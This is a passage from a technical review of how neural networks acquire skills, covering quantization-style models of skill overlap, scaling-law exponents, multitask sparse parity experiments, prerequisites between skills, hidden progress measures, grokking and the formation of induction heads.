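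| Resource model, N_0 = 0.1 | 23% | 3.0 |
| Resource model, N_0 = 1 | 23% | 6.8 |
| Gradient flow | 23% | 9 |

The shape of the second curve changes as well. Under gradient flow, skill 2 is learned fastest at the start. In the Resource model without waste, it starts at a tenth of full speed and reaches full speed as skill 1 is completed. Nearly a quarter of skill 2 has already been learned when skill 1 reaches 90 per cent, although on a plot its curve looks flat at first and then rises sharply.

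The skills still compete in this model. If the examples for skill 1 were removed, skill 2 would reach 90 per cent in 0.9/η instead of 1.9/η. Under gradient flow, the same removal would make no difference, provided that the remaining examples kept their weight in the loss. The test for dependence can therefore distinguish two rules under which the skills overlap by exactly the same amount.

The relation also shows how far apart two skills' frequencies must be for learning to be strictly sequential. When skill i is 90 per cent learned, skill j has reached 1 − 0.1^(p_j/p_i). For skill j to be below 10 per cent at that point, it must be about 22 times rarer. In a power law, the first two skills are that far apart only if frequencies fall at least as fast as k^(−4.45). For the hundredth and hundred-and-first skills, frequencies must fall at least as fast as about k^(−310). With α = 0.4, the second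 skill is 58 per cent learned when the first reaches 90 per cent. The linear model's count of partly learned skills, from rank k to about rank 9k, therefore applies unchanged to the Resource model.

Liu and colleagues saw the same limit when they simulated the Geometry model with sign descent. They tried two to ten skills, with frequencies that fell as 1/k, 1/k² or 1/k⁴. The Domino effect seemed to hold only for the steeper power laws and the first few skills. The other curves were smoother and overlapped.

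Sign descent can hold back the rare skill more than the conserved relation predicts. In the rotated quadratic loss, x_2 has not moved by the time x_1 has fallen by 89 per cent, whereas the relation would put x_2 about 20 per cent of the way. But the mixing in that example is perfectly even. With random directions, some parameters hardly matter for the common skill, and the rare skill can make progress through those.

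Cross-entropy loss, by contrast, increases the overlap. Its gradient fades slowly as a skill improves, so a common skill keeps taking up capacity long after the network has mostly learned it. In the two-answer version of the Geometry model, the level of skill i satisfies s_i + e^(s_i) = 1 + p_iτ, where τ is a time variable shared by all skills. With frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 again, by the time the probability of the wrong answer has fallen by 90 per cent for skill 1, it has fallen by 42 per cent for skill 2.

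### The evidence from step exponents

Scaling laws might seem to offer a test, because strict sequence implies equal exponents for parameters and training steps, while independent learning implies a smaller exponent for steps. The exponents below use the quantization model's notation; Liu and colleagues write α for what that model calls α + 1. For independent learning, the quantization model's exponents are α for parameters and α/(α+1) for steps. Strict sequence leaves the parameter exponent unchanged. But if each skill takes the same time and starts when the previous one ends, the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the step exponent is also α.

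The best-known exponents come from the Chinchilla study of 2022, for which researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They reported exponents of 0.339 for parameters and 0.285 for data. Liu and colleagues treat data as a stand-in for steps. With a parameter exponent of 0.339, independent learning predicts a data exponent of 0.253 and strict sequence predicts 0.339, so the reported value is closer to independent learning. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published plot and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their fit gave 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data, each with a standard error of 0.02. This data exponent is within one standard error of the 0.348 that strict sequence predicts and about five standard errors from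 the 0.258 that independent learning predicts.

The near-equality of the two exponents is more certain than the value of either. If they are equal, the best model size for a given amount of computation grows as that amount to the power 0.5. Independent learning with α = 0.348 would make this power 0.43. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated 0.51, and *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), which recovered 115 data points from another copy of the Chinchilla results, estimates 0.50 with a confidence interval about 0.045 wide.

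But equal exponents do not imply that skills are learned in sequence. In the Resource model without waste, the elapsed time is (s_1 + s_2 + …)/η, the total progress so far divided by the speed. The number of skills learned therefore grows in proportion to time, and the step exponent is α, although the skills overlap exactly as much as under gradient flow. If some capacity is wasted, each skill's learning time has a second part, proportional to N_0/p_k. This part grows faster with k than the first, so the step exponent eventually drops back to α/(α+1), though the overlap is still the same.

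The prediction for parameters is no firmer. Minniti and colleagues allow rarer quanta to take up more parameters. If the number of parameters that quantum k needs grows as k^δ, the parameter exponent becomes α/(1+δ). Independent learning then gives 0.35 for both exponents if α and δ are both about 0.54. In the Geometry model, interference between skills also changes the parameter exponent. With frequencies that fall as 1/k, the simplest theory predicts an exponent of zero, but Liu and colleagues measured about 0.34 in simulations with 1,000 skills. The match with Chinchilla may be a coincidence, but it means that one cannot confidently infer α from a parameter exponent.

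Newer fits have not helped decide between the two accounts. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) cites typical exponents of 0.06 for parameters and 0.20 for data, and neither account predicts a data exponent more than three times the parameter exponent. But it converts benchmark scores into a kind of loss, so its numbers are only loosely comparable. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) fits a separate token exponent for each of four optimizers, which is closer to the comparison the theory requires. However, it has only three model sizes, so it has to assume one shared exponent for size. Its formula also gives different token exponents for a model of fixed size and an infinitely large one, so there is no single number to compare with α/(α+1).

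Part of the difficulty is the formula used in the Chinchilla fits, which adds a power law for parameters to another for data. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), this formula often fits significantly worse than other methods and lacks theoretical support. Even if one accepts the formula, quite different values of its constants can fit the same results almost equally well. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) found this on four sets of training runs, including Besiroglu and colleagues' reconstruction. Among fits at least as good as the standard one, estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss well beyond the observed range differed by factors of 14 to 146.

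Error may not fall as a power law in the number of training steps. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) analyzes a model that predicts each word from the one before, where the k-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k. To reduce the error to a fraction ε of its initial value, gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows as d^(1−ε), where d is the vocabulary size. Its error therefore falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. For sign descent, the number of steps grows only as √d. This difference is good evidence that the optimizer changes how learning time depends on frequency, which the original quantization model ignores, but it does not show how much the learning of different words overlaps.

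### Prerequisites

A prerequisite can also delay a skill, because until the network learns the prerequisite, it cannot make much use of the later skill's examples, even if there are plenty of them. Liu and colleagues add this to the Resource model by multiplying the learning speed of a dependent skill by a gate. If skill 3 requires both skill 1 and skill 2, the gate is (s_1s_2)^γ, which is closed while either prerequisite is at zero and fully open when both are complete. If either prerequisite is enough, the gate depends on whichever is further along. In one simulation, three skills form a chain, and the network learns them in order even though the first is the rarest and the last is the most common.

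The value of γ determines whether such a chain is strictly sequential. With γ = 1, the dependent skill is learned at half speed when a single prerequisite is half learned, so the two overlap. With a large γ, the dependent skill makes almost no progress until the prerequisite is almost fully learned. Liu and colleagues print a value of 0.01, which would let the dependent skill be learned at 91 per cent of full speed when both prerequisites are 1 per cent learned. This value is hard to reconcile with the delay their simulations are meant to reproduce, and may be a misprint.

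Minniti and colleagues derive the effect of prerequisites from gradient descent. They call the use frequency of quantum q its demand, p_q. Suppose that, given what the network has already learned, a certain direction in parameter space builds q. Let d_q be how far the parameters must move along it before q works reliably, and let s_q be the average push in that direction from an example that requires q. (This s is a gradient, not a skill level.) Other examples contribute nothing systematic, so each step moves the parameters by about η p_qs_q, and learning q takes

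T_q ≈ d_q / (η p_qs_q)

The ratio κ_q = d_q/s_q is the conditional complexity of q, which combines the distance to the solution with how weakly the gradient points towards it. The learning time is proportional to κ_q/p_q. If all quanta were equally complex, this would be the 1/p_k rule of the quantization model. But κ_q can fall when the network learns something else. For example, x⁸ may be very hard to learn directly, but much easier once the network can square a number and apply that operation three times.

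Suppose, for example, that r has a demand of 0.1 and a complexity of 1, while q has a demand of 0.2 and a complexity of 20, which falls to 1 once the network has learned r. Learning r takes 10 units of time and q then takes another 5, whereas learning q directly would take 100. So the network learns r first, although q is twice as common. If the demand for r were only 0.005, learning it would take 200 units, and the network would learn q directly before it learned r. In that case r would not be a prerequisite. Minniti and colleagues therefore define prerequisites relative to a particular course of training, and in their parity experiments changing the frequencies reversed most of the order.

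These relations form a partial order, so some pairs of quanta have a fixed order and others have none. At any moment, the quanta that the network can learn next are those whose prerequisites it already has, a set that Minniti and colleagues call the frontier. If each quantum in a chain requires the previous one, the network must learn them in sequence. Quanta on different branches don't constrain each other's order, and gradient descent works on the whole frontier at once because every batch can contain examples for any quantum in it.

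How much prerequisites force a network to learn in sequence depends on how they are arranged. Suppose that each quantum makes two more specialized ones learnable, and that quanta at each level are 2.64 times rarer than those one level above. The number of quanta doubles with every level, so frequency falls with rank roughly as k^(−1.4), which corresponds to α = 0.4. A tree of a million quanta then has only 20 levels, and no quantum has more than 19 prerequisites. If all quanta are equally complex and each level starts only when the one above is complete, the network learns the levels one after another, but it learns the half a million quanta in the last level in parallel. For a quantum deep in the tree, learning the prerequisites takes up about 38 per cent of the time until that quantum is learned. The step exponent is still α/(α+1), the same as when quanta are learned independently.

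Minniti and colleagues assume that learning is abrupt, so they cannot use this theory to show it. They describe the network's state as the set of quanta it has acquired, and their update rule adds one quantum at a time, always the frontier quantum with the highest priority, p_q/κ_q. This description doesn't include half-learned quanta, although the derivation of T_q relies on the parameters gradually covering the distance d_q. If r becomes useful when it is only half learned, κ_q starts to fall before r is complete, and q can improve alongside it. Their parity experiments suggest this kind of soft dependence, since each extra level of depth multiplied the learning time by only about 1.14 after they accounted for frequency.

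## Experiments on tasks whose skills are known

The models in the last two sections differ on how much skills overlap and whether common skills delay rare ones. They are hard to test on language because nobody has a list of the skills it requires. Researchers have therefore trained networks on artificial tasks, mostly multitask sparse parity and its variants. Because they chose the subtasks, they know exactly how common each one is and can measure the loss on each separately.

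### How multitask sparse parity works

Consider a small version with three subtasks and six random bits. One input might be

010 101101

The second of the three control bits is on, so this is an example of subtask 2. Suppose subtask 2 uses the second, third and sixth random bits, which here are 0, 1 and 1. An even number of them are on, so the correct answer is 0. Flipping the third random bit would change the answer to 1, while flipping the first would have no effect. The input doesn't show which positions matter, so the network has to learn them from examples, separately for each subtask.

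Learning only some of the relevant bits does not lower the loss on this task. Suppose the network uses the second and third bits but not the sixth. The sixth bit is 1 half the time, so the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the other two are. The loss stays at one bit, the same as for guessing, until the network uses all three positions together. This is why the loss on a parity subtask has a long plateau and then a steep drop. The network can make progress during the plateau without lowering the loss. Because an abrupt drop on a single subtask is almost guaranteed, these experiments are more informative about when the drops happen and whether one affects another.

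### Learning time and frequency

Michaud and colleagues used 500 subtasks, each of which was to compute the parity of three out of 100 random bits. The kth most common subtask had a frequency proportional to k^(−1.4), which means α = 0.4. They trained networks with one hidden layer using Adam, on batches of 20,000 new examples. Each batch had about 6,900 examples of the most common subtask and about one of the rarest. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell smoothly.

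However, learning time grew somewhat more slowly with rarity than the quantization model assumes. It was proportional to p^(−0.81) rather than p^(−1), counting a subtask as learned once its loss was below 0.1 bits. A subtask 100 times rarer than another took about 42 times as long to learn. If the network had learned the subtasks strictly one after another and spent the same time on each, learning time would have been proportional to the rank k, and therefore to p^(−0.71) at α = 0.4. The measured exponent lies between the two predictions.

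This suggests that the subtasks affect each other. Adam may be one reason, since it can speed up learning of the rare subtasks once the network has learned the common ones. Rare subtasks might also benefit from what the network has already learned, because each random bit belongs to 15 subtasks on average. These runs can't distinguish the two explanations, because they all included the common subtasks. The exponent is also weak evidence about overlap, because in the Resource model, competition changes the learning times without changing the overlap.

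The average loss fell as a power of the number of steps with an exponent of about 0.45, compared with a prediction of 0.29. Even strict sequence predicts only 0.40, so the order of learning cannot be the whole explanation. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that the finite number of subtasks also matters. Learning times proportional to p^(−0.81) raise the predicted exponent only to 0.35. But the theory assumes an endless list of subtasks, and this list ends at 500, so the loss has to reach zero at a finite point and falls faster than a power law on the way there. By the time the network has learned ten subtasks, this effect raises the exponent from 0.35 to about 0.45, and the effect grows from then on. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* derives a similar correction for finite lists and finds that it improves the fit to simulations. The learning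 times of single subtasks are therefore better evidence of interaction than the exponent of the average loss.

Minniti and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 64 subtasks, each the parity of two bits, with frequencies that fell as 1/k. They again used Adam, but with two hidden layers and batches of 512. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the median subtask's drop. The smooth average was clearly made of abrupt drops, but they didn't necessarily come one at a time. If 64 drops of equal length were spread evenly over that range, about three would be in progress at any moment. This estimate is rough because the average gives common subtasks more weight and the real drops were not evenly spaced.

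The order in this experiment was also less strict than the theory suggests. The rank correlation between a subtask's frequency and its learning time was −0.80, where −1 would mean that the network learned the subtasks exactly in order of frequency. Two repeat runs with different initial weights gave −0.77 and −0.71, and two runs with the frequencies assigned to different subtasks gave −0.71 and −0.63. All the subtasks were two-bit parities, so they were nominally equal in complexity. Minniti and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to differences in how easy the subtasks were to optimize and to the bits that subtasks share.

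### Do rare subtasks wait for common ones?

The most direct evidence that skills can develop independently comes from *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*. A real network has to discover the functions that the S-curve formula takes as given, so the researchers added a constant to the formula to slow the predicted learning. They set it by training a two-layer network on a single parity skill, which took about 22 times as long as the formula predicts without the constant. Then they trained the same kind of network on five skills at once, with frequencies that fell as k^(−1.6), and used the formula with the same constant to predict all five curves.

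The predicted rises matched the observed ones closely, except that the network took longer than predicted to finish learning each skill. This comes close to a removal test, because the constant came from a network trained without the other four skills. If the common skills had delayed the rare ones, the rare ones would have risen later than predicted. The network was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, for which the theory predicts independence if the skills do not share parameters. These skills shared a hidden layer, so the theory did not guarantee this result.

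The experiment shows that skills are learned abruptly and in order, but not that each is finished before the next begins. The most common skill was three times as frequent as the second, but the fourth was only 1.4 times as frequent as the fifth. According to the formula, learning of the fourth and fifth overlaps unless the initial strength is below about four millionths of the target. The researchers also trained a transformer, the architecture behind language models, on five parity skills with frequencies proportional to k^(−1.9). The time a skill took to reach 5 per cent of full strength was proportional to k^1.9, and so inversely proportional to its frequency, again as independent learning predicts.

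They also varied the size of the training set and of the network, rather than the training time. For the single skill, the fitted formula gave a requirement of about 800 examples and four hidden neurons, and these numbers roughly predicted when each of the five skills would appear. With few examples of a skill, the network learned less of it than the formula predicted, so the rise was more abrupt. The researchers suggest that the network treats a handful of rare examples as noise. The results for network size varied a lot between runs, and occasionally a small network learned a rarer skill instead of a more common one. This departs from the quantization model's fixed list, in which a smaller network always has the more common quanta.

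The result was quite different in the two-task run that led Liu and colleagues to the Domino effect, where a task ten times rarer than the other took only about twice as long to learn. They used Adam instead of plain gradient descent, which probably explains much of the difference.

The network learned the two tasks in order in this run, and the late start of the second strongly suggests that the network did not begin learning it until it had learned the first. But a ratio of two does not rule out overlap, since skills in the Resource model can overlap and still give a similar ratio. On a parity task, the plateau could hide early progress on the second skill. Training on the second task alone, with the same weight in the loss, would have shown how much of the delay was due to the first.

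If the optimizer matters this much, changing it should change the scaling exponents. Liu and colleagues tested this on the 500-subtask version with four settings of Adam, ranging from sign descent to averaging the size of the gradient over about ten thousand steps.

The exponents depended on the settings, but no setting matched either the independent or the sequential prediction throughout. For the best-performing settings, the step exponents mostly fell between the α/(α+1) predicted for independent learning and the α predicted for strictly sequential learning. The runs are good evidence that the optimizer matters. But they don't reliably show how much the learning of different subtasks overlapped, because the parameter exponents tended to fall in the same range, although both accounts predict α for those. The step exponents also came from only 500 subtasks and a short stretch of training,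 between 1,000 and 10,000 steps.

### Subtasks built from other subtasks

In ordinary multitask parity, solving one subtask never requires the answer to another. Liu and colleagues tested a case where the answers to other subtasks might help. They trained a small network on three equally frequent parity tasks at once. The first used bits 1 and 2, the second used bits 3 and 4, and the third used all four, so its answer is the parity of the other two answers. The network started to improve quickly on the third task just after it had learned the other two.

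The network could have started learning the third task late simply because a four-bit parity is harder than a two-bit one. To check, the researchers replaced that task with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is equally hard but unrelated to the first two tasks. The network took much longer to learn it. So learning the first two tasks had helped the network learn the original third task, and the late start is good evidence that progress on it depended on learning them first.

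Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, ran the corresponding removal test. They used four "atomic" subtasks, each the parity of a different set of four bits. Each subtask had a control bit, and when all four control bits were on, the task was "composite" and the answer was the parity of all 16 bits. They trained 40 networks with two hidden layers on equal numbers of examples of each atomic subtask and the composite task. The networks learned the atomic subtasks first, and 27 of the 40 also learned the composite task within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million.

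None of the 40 networks trained on composite examples alone learned the composite subtask within two billion examples. They saw five times as many composite examples as the networks in the mixed runs, because their batches contained nothing else. At least for this amount of training, the atomic subtasks were a prerequisite, but they did not guarantee success, since 13 of the 40 networks in the mixed runs still failed.

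This is probably because finding 16 relevant bits directly is extremely hard, while combining four known parities is no harder than learning a four-bit parity. A network with two hidden layers could compute the atomic parities in the first and combine them in the second. With only one hidden layer, 19 networks learned the composite instead of 27, and they took much longer. But even the networks with one hidden layer did better than those that saw only composite examples, so the atomic examples must also have helped in some way other than letting one layer build on another. The authors call their task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether effects this strong occur in real tasks.

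Minniti and colleagues show that the order in which a network learns skills can depend on the data. In their hierarchical version of sparse parity, a parent subtask is an ordinary two-bit parity. A child subtask applies NAND to the parent's answer and a two-bit parity of its own. NAND gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. The network receives only the bits, a label for the subtask and the correct answer, so it doesn't have to compute the parent's answer to get the child's.

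They varied how often child subtasks appeared relative to their parents and counted how many of 96 children, over three runs, the network learned before the parent. When children were 1.1 times as frequent, it learned none of them first. At twice the frequency it learned 7 first, and at five times it learned 73. Changing only the frequencies changed the order, so the parent was not a strict prerequisite, even in the runs where the network always learned it first. The contrast with the 16-bit composite makes sense because a child here involves only about four bits, which a network can learn directly from enough examples.

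In a deeper hierarchy of 60 subtasks, the learning time was proportional to p^(−0.98), almost exactly the 1/p that the quantization model predicts. Frequency explained most of the variation in learning time, and depth in the hierarchy explained little more. The 2023 runs, which also used a different network and different frequencies, gave an exponent of −0.81, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

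A network can also learn a composed subtask in more than one step. In another experiment, Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 32 subtasks. The answer to each was the NAND of a private bit, used by that subtask alone, and a three-bit parity shared by eight subtasks. If the network has learned to use only the private bit, its loss is zero when that bit is 0, because the answer must be 1. When the private bit is 1, the answer depends on the parity and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the loss is one bit. The average loss is half a bit, compared with 0.81 bits for a network that has learned neither part.

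The loss on one of the subtasks followed this pattern. It had fallen to about half a bit when the measure for the private part passed 80 per cent at step 750, and it stayed there for more than 10,000 steps before dropping again. The parts were learned at very different times, and the composed subtask was half learned for most of the run. But this was one subtask in one run, and the match between parts and drops was imperfect. The network first answered every test example correctly at step 11,400, before the measure for the shared part passed 80 per cent at step 12,550. The authors caution that the network may not compute the answer from these two parts.

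Even on parity, networks can forget subtasks they have learned. Some networks trained on larger hierarchies of 504 subtasks, to test the scaling laws, temporarily forgot subtasks late in training. The parameter exponents in those runs were within 6 per cent of the predicted values, but the step exponents were much less stable. For a predicted step exponent of 0.25, a fit to the whole chosen stretch of training gave 0.29, while the earlier half gave 0.43 and the later half 0.12. This instability is another reason not to infer the order of learning from the slope of an average loss curve.

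### Beyond parity

The main limitation of these experiments is that researchers chose parity because it produces plateaus. Parity was already known for sudden drops in loss when Michaud and colleagues built their multitask version. The drops happen because partial knowledge of the bits doesn't help, which is specific to parity. Most language skills are probably different, since a model that has learned half the rules for commas should predict commas better than one that has learned none. Minniti and colleagues acknowledge that a network may be able to acquire each parity "in one coordinated change".

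Parity's subtasks are also separate by construction, at least in the basic version, where every example belongs to exactly one. The quantization model's first hypothesis, that a prediction problem splits into separate pieces, is therefore true of the data before training starts. The experiments can show what follows from the hypothesis, but not whether it holds for text. The findings on whether removing one subtask delays another depend somewhat less on the choice of parity, since the task itself doesn't determine the answer.

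Minniti and colleagues moved towards a more natural task by training a small three-layer Transformer to turn digits into English words, for example 346 into "three hundred forty six", using 300 numbers of up to six digits. They inferred the subtasks from the training process instead of defining them in advance. At each stage of training, they estimated how much the current updates were improving the prediction of each word. They then grouped predictions that improved at the same times and attributed each group to one candidate quantum.

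This gave 13 units. Three of them made nearly all their progress before the first saved checkpoint after the start, so the network learned them together or too close together to tell apart. The other ten made their progress in separate intervals between about step 250 and step 1,500, so a single run contained both parallel and staggered learning. In a finer breakdown into 22 units, those learned later tended to be rarer, as the theory predicts.

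However, the method assumes part of what needs testing. It requires that each prediction either belong to a unit or not, and that units only help predictions, never harm them. Under these restrictions, the units explained between 45 and 53 per cent of the variation in how much the updates helped different predictions. The same number of components without the restrictions explained between 75 and 79 per cent. Much of the learning therefore did not fit into yes-or-no units, although the method did not force the units to develop in separate bands. These results all come from one training run, and the authors have not yet checked whether other runs would produce the same units.

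Prerequisites also seem to matter less in tasks other than parity. In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) continued training a 125-million-parameter language model on chains of simple logical statements, such as "b is not y" and "y is not r". Finding the third variable in a chain requires working through the first two. The model reached a fixed target loss on the third variable in 36 per cent fewer steps when trained on a balanced mixture of examples about all three variables than when trained on examples about the third alone. Since only a third of the mixture concerned the third variable, the model needed about a fifth as many examples about that variable. But it could also learn to find the third variable from those examples alone, unlike the networks that never learned the 16-bit parity.

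They found a similar speed-up in three-digit addition, where the model learned to predict the last digit of a sum in 32 per cent fewer steps if it also practised the tens digit. The last digit does not depend on the tens digit, so one skill can speed up the learning of another without being a logical component of it.

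## Measurements inside networks before the loss drops

A network may learn a skill gradually even if its loss on that skill stays flat for most of a run and then drops suddenly. The loss depends only on the network's outputs, and the weights may have been moving towards the solution long before the outputs improved. To find out, researchers look for a progress measure, which is a quantity inside the network that improves earlier and more smoothly than the loss and has a causal link to the eventual drop.

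### Hidden progress on parity

Barak, Edelman and colleagues introduced progress measures in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). They trained several kinds of network on a single parity task, where the answer depends on k of the n input bits, and saw the usual plateau and steep drop. One possible explanation is random search. Since the loss isn't improving, perhaps training noise just pushes the weights around until they happen to land on a solution. Barak and colleagues reject this for several reasons:

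- Random initial weights are close to a solution with a probability that falls exponentially with n. The measured learning times grew only as a power of n, with a larger exponent for larger k, so the networks were far faster than a blind search.
- A random search is as likely to succeed at one step as at any other, so a few runs should have succeeded very early. None did.
- Runs that started from the same weights but saw different random examples took similar amounts of time. If success were a matter of luck, they would have varied widely.

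Their explanation is that the gradient contains a weak signal about the relevant bits from the first step. We can calculate the size of this signal for a neuron with 51 inputs, each +1 or −1, that outputs their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the initial weights are also +1 or −1 and four of the bits matter, the average gradient is about 16 times as large on the weights of the relevant bits as on the others. Even on the relevant weights, though, it is only about 0.001 per example, while random variation between examples is about 0.7. The signal grows in proportion to the number of examples and the noise in proportion to its square root, so the two become equal after about 380,000 examples. Until then, the neuron's weights look almost random, although those for the relevant bits are steadily drifting in a useful direction.

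Barak and colleagues track how far the weights have moved from their initial values. This distance grows throughout the plateau, while the loss stays at chance. The growth alone would be weak evidence of learning, because weights on a random walk also move away from their initial values. The stronger evidence is that the loss starts to fall only once the weights on the relevant bits exceed all the others, so the network has been separating relevant from irrelevant bits for most of the run.

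The plateau also depends on the architecture. When Barak and colleagues trained very wide networks with polynomial activation functions on the parity task, the loss fell without a plateau.

### A circuit that forms under a flat test loss

Weight movement is a crude measure because it does not show what the network is computing. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) first worked out the algorithm of a finished network and then looked for traces of it in earlier checkpoints. They trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which here meant adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and giving the remainder after division by 113. They used 30 per cent of all possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network soon answered every training example correctly, but test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 epochs (passes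 through the training set) and then rose to nearly 100 per cent. This delayed generalization is called grokking.

The network solves the task by turning numbers into angles:

1. It represents each input, a and b, by the sine and cosine of wa and wb, where w is a whole multiple of 2π/113.
2. It combines these to get the sine and cosine of w(a + b), using the trigonometric identities for sums of angles.
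3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

A single value of w would hardly be enough, because the strongest wrong answer would score 0.998. The network used five values. With equal weights, the correct answer would score 5 and no other answer would score above 2.6. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of these five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent.

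This gave them two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the five frequencies are missing, so it rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit for examples it had memorized. The measures divide training into three phases:

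| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | stays high | falls | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The circuit formed over about 8,000 epochs while the test loss barely changed. Nanda and colleagues attribute its growth to weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training. The circuit does the task with smaller weights than memorization needs, so weight decay favours it and eventually removes the memorized solution. The test loss drops during this removal.

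Unlike in parity, where partial progress does not lower the loss, the unfinished circuit in modular addition was already useful, since the restricted loss was falling. Memorization elsewhere in the network hid the circuit's effect on new examples. A skill can therefore be partly working while the loss is still flat.

The result may not carry over to language models in the same form. The networks grokked only with weight decay or some other regularization, and with enough training data the gap between training and test loss disappeared. Both losses still dropped sharply with that much data, so memorization cannot be the only cause of sudden drops.

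Nanda and colleagues also needed the finished circuit to define their measures, and they say they cannot predict when the drop will come. Researchers still usually derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of AI systems. The review describes grokking as the setting with the most complete demonstration.

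Later experiments found hidden progress even when memorization was not a factor. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) studies a shallow transformer that learns to add neighbouring numbers in a moving window. The network trained on fresh examples throughout, so its training and test losses were nearly identical. Its attention still shifted gradually towards the correct positions before the loss dropped.

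In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results. They trained transformers on ten algorithmic tasks with increasing amounts of computation, and checked which intermediate results could be read from the networks' internal activations. Some of these features appeared while the loss was still flat ("quiet" features), but others appeared suddenly, when the loss dropped ("loud" features). Disrupting a single feature could badly damage performance, which shows that the networks use at least some of these features, but not whether the features' appearance caused the drop. The loud features also suggest that not everything inside a network develops gradually.

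### The formation of induction heads

The best-known sudden change in language models is the formation of induction heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head completes repeated sequences. If "leys" followed "Durs" earlier in the text, the head makes "leys" more likely the next time "Durs" appears. This takes at least two heads. A previous-token head in an earlier layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it. The induction head then finds a token whose mark matches the current token and copies that token to the output.

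Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, examined 34 transformers during training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. During the same period, these models became much better at using earlier text. Their loss was lower on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th, and this difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). The change produced a visible bump in the average loss.

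To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single layer could do the work of both heads. One-layer models then made the jump too, and deeper models made it earlier. In small models, removing the induction heads removed much of the ability to use earlier text. The evidence for large models is weaker, partly because each had only about 15 checkpoints.

The window takes up only 1 or 2 per cent of a large model's training. But it ends at twice the number of tokens at which it begins, so the change took about as long as all the training before it. The change looks abrupt mainly because training continues for so long afterwards.

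Olsson and colleagues showed that the circuit formed quickly, but not which part of it delayed the rest. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues tested this directly in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024). They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of two labelled images followed by a third from the same class as one of the first two. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the network had to find the matching image and copy its label. It first learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence, stayed at 50 per cent accuracy for a while, and then improved to almost 100 per cent.

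Their method, called clamping, supplies the correct result of one part of the computation from the start of training. The network then has to learn only the remaining parts. This is better evidence than a progress measure, because it changes the learning process instead of just observing it. They applied it to a network with a single induction head:

- With perfect attention to the previous token supplied, the loss curve kept a similar shape. Researchers often use this attention pattern as a progress measure, but learning it was evidently not the main obstacle.
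- With the whole first-layer computation supplied, the drop was still sudden and took about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000.
- With everything except copying supplied, the loss fell smoothly from the start.
- With everything except the induction head's matching step supplied, the loss also fell more or less smoothly.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the subcircuits for first-layer computation, matching and copying interact. They compare this to learning a product of three quantities, which has the same feedback as the multilinear model but with one more factor. Supplying the other factors replaces the S-curve with the smooth approach of the linear model.

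The parts develop together, and the data determine which is slowest, so no single part always triggers the drop. Adding image classes slowed the learning of matching but not copying, and adding labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the drop in the full network.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by studying the weights directly in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025). They proved that, for a minimal task and a modified transformer, training stays within 19 dimensions of the parameter space. In their experiments, only three of these dimensions accounted for the induction head's emergence. They also found that the time until it emerges grows with the square of the context length. The quantization model's rule that learning time is proportional to 1/p_k does not include this factor, unless context length counts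 as part of the quantum's difficulty.

Other tasks produce several stages. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes transformers trained on sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. The transformers first treat all symbols as equally likely, then use how often each symbol has occurred in the sequence, and finally switch rapidly to using pairs of symbols. Although the second stage comes before the third, it does not seem to be a prerequisite for it, and the evidence suggests that the simpler solution delays the better one. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) reports several phases of circuit formation when a network has to infer the task itself from context, compared with one phase for a standard induction head.

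Even after an induction circuit has formed, its parts can change. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) measures every head at each checkpoint in three language models with about a billion active parameters, rather than tracing the final circuit back through training. All three models acquired the induction function early, in Pythia's case after about 6 billion tokens, but some of the heads responsible later stopped performing it. In one model, the selectivity scores of the two strongest heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1, below the study's threshold of 50 for an induction head. A progress measure that follows only the final heads would miss these early ones and could date the function's appearance too late.

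### Discrete in function or in formation

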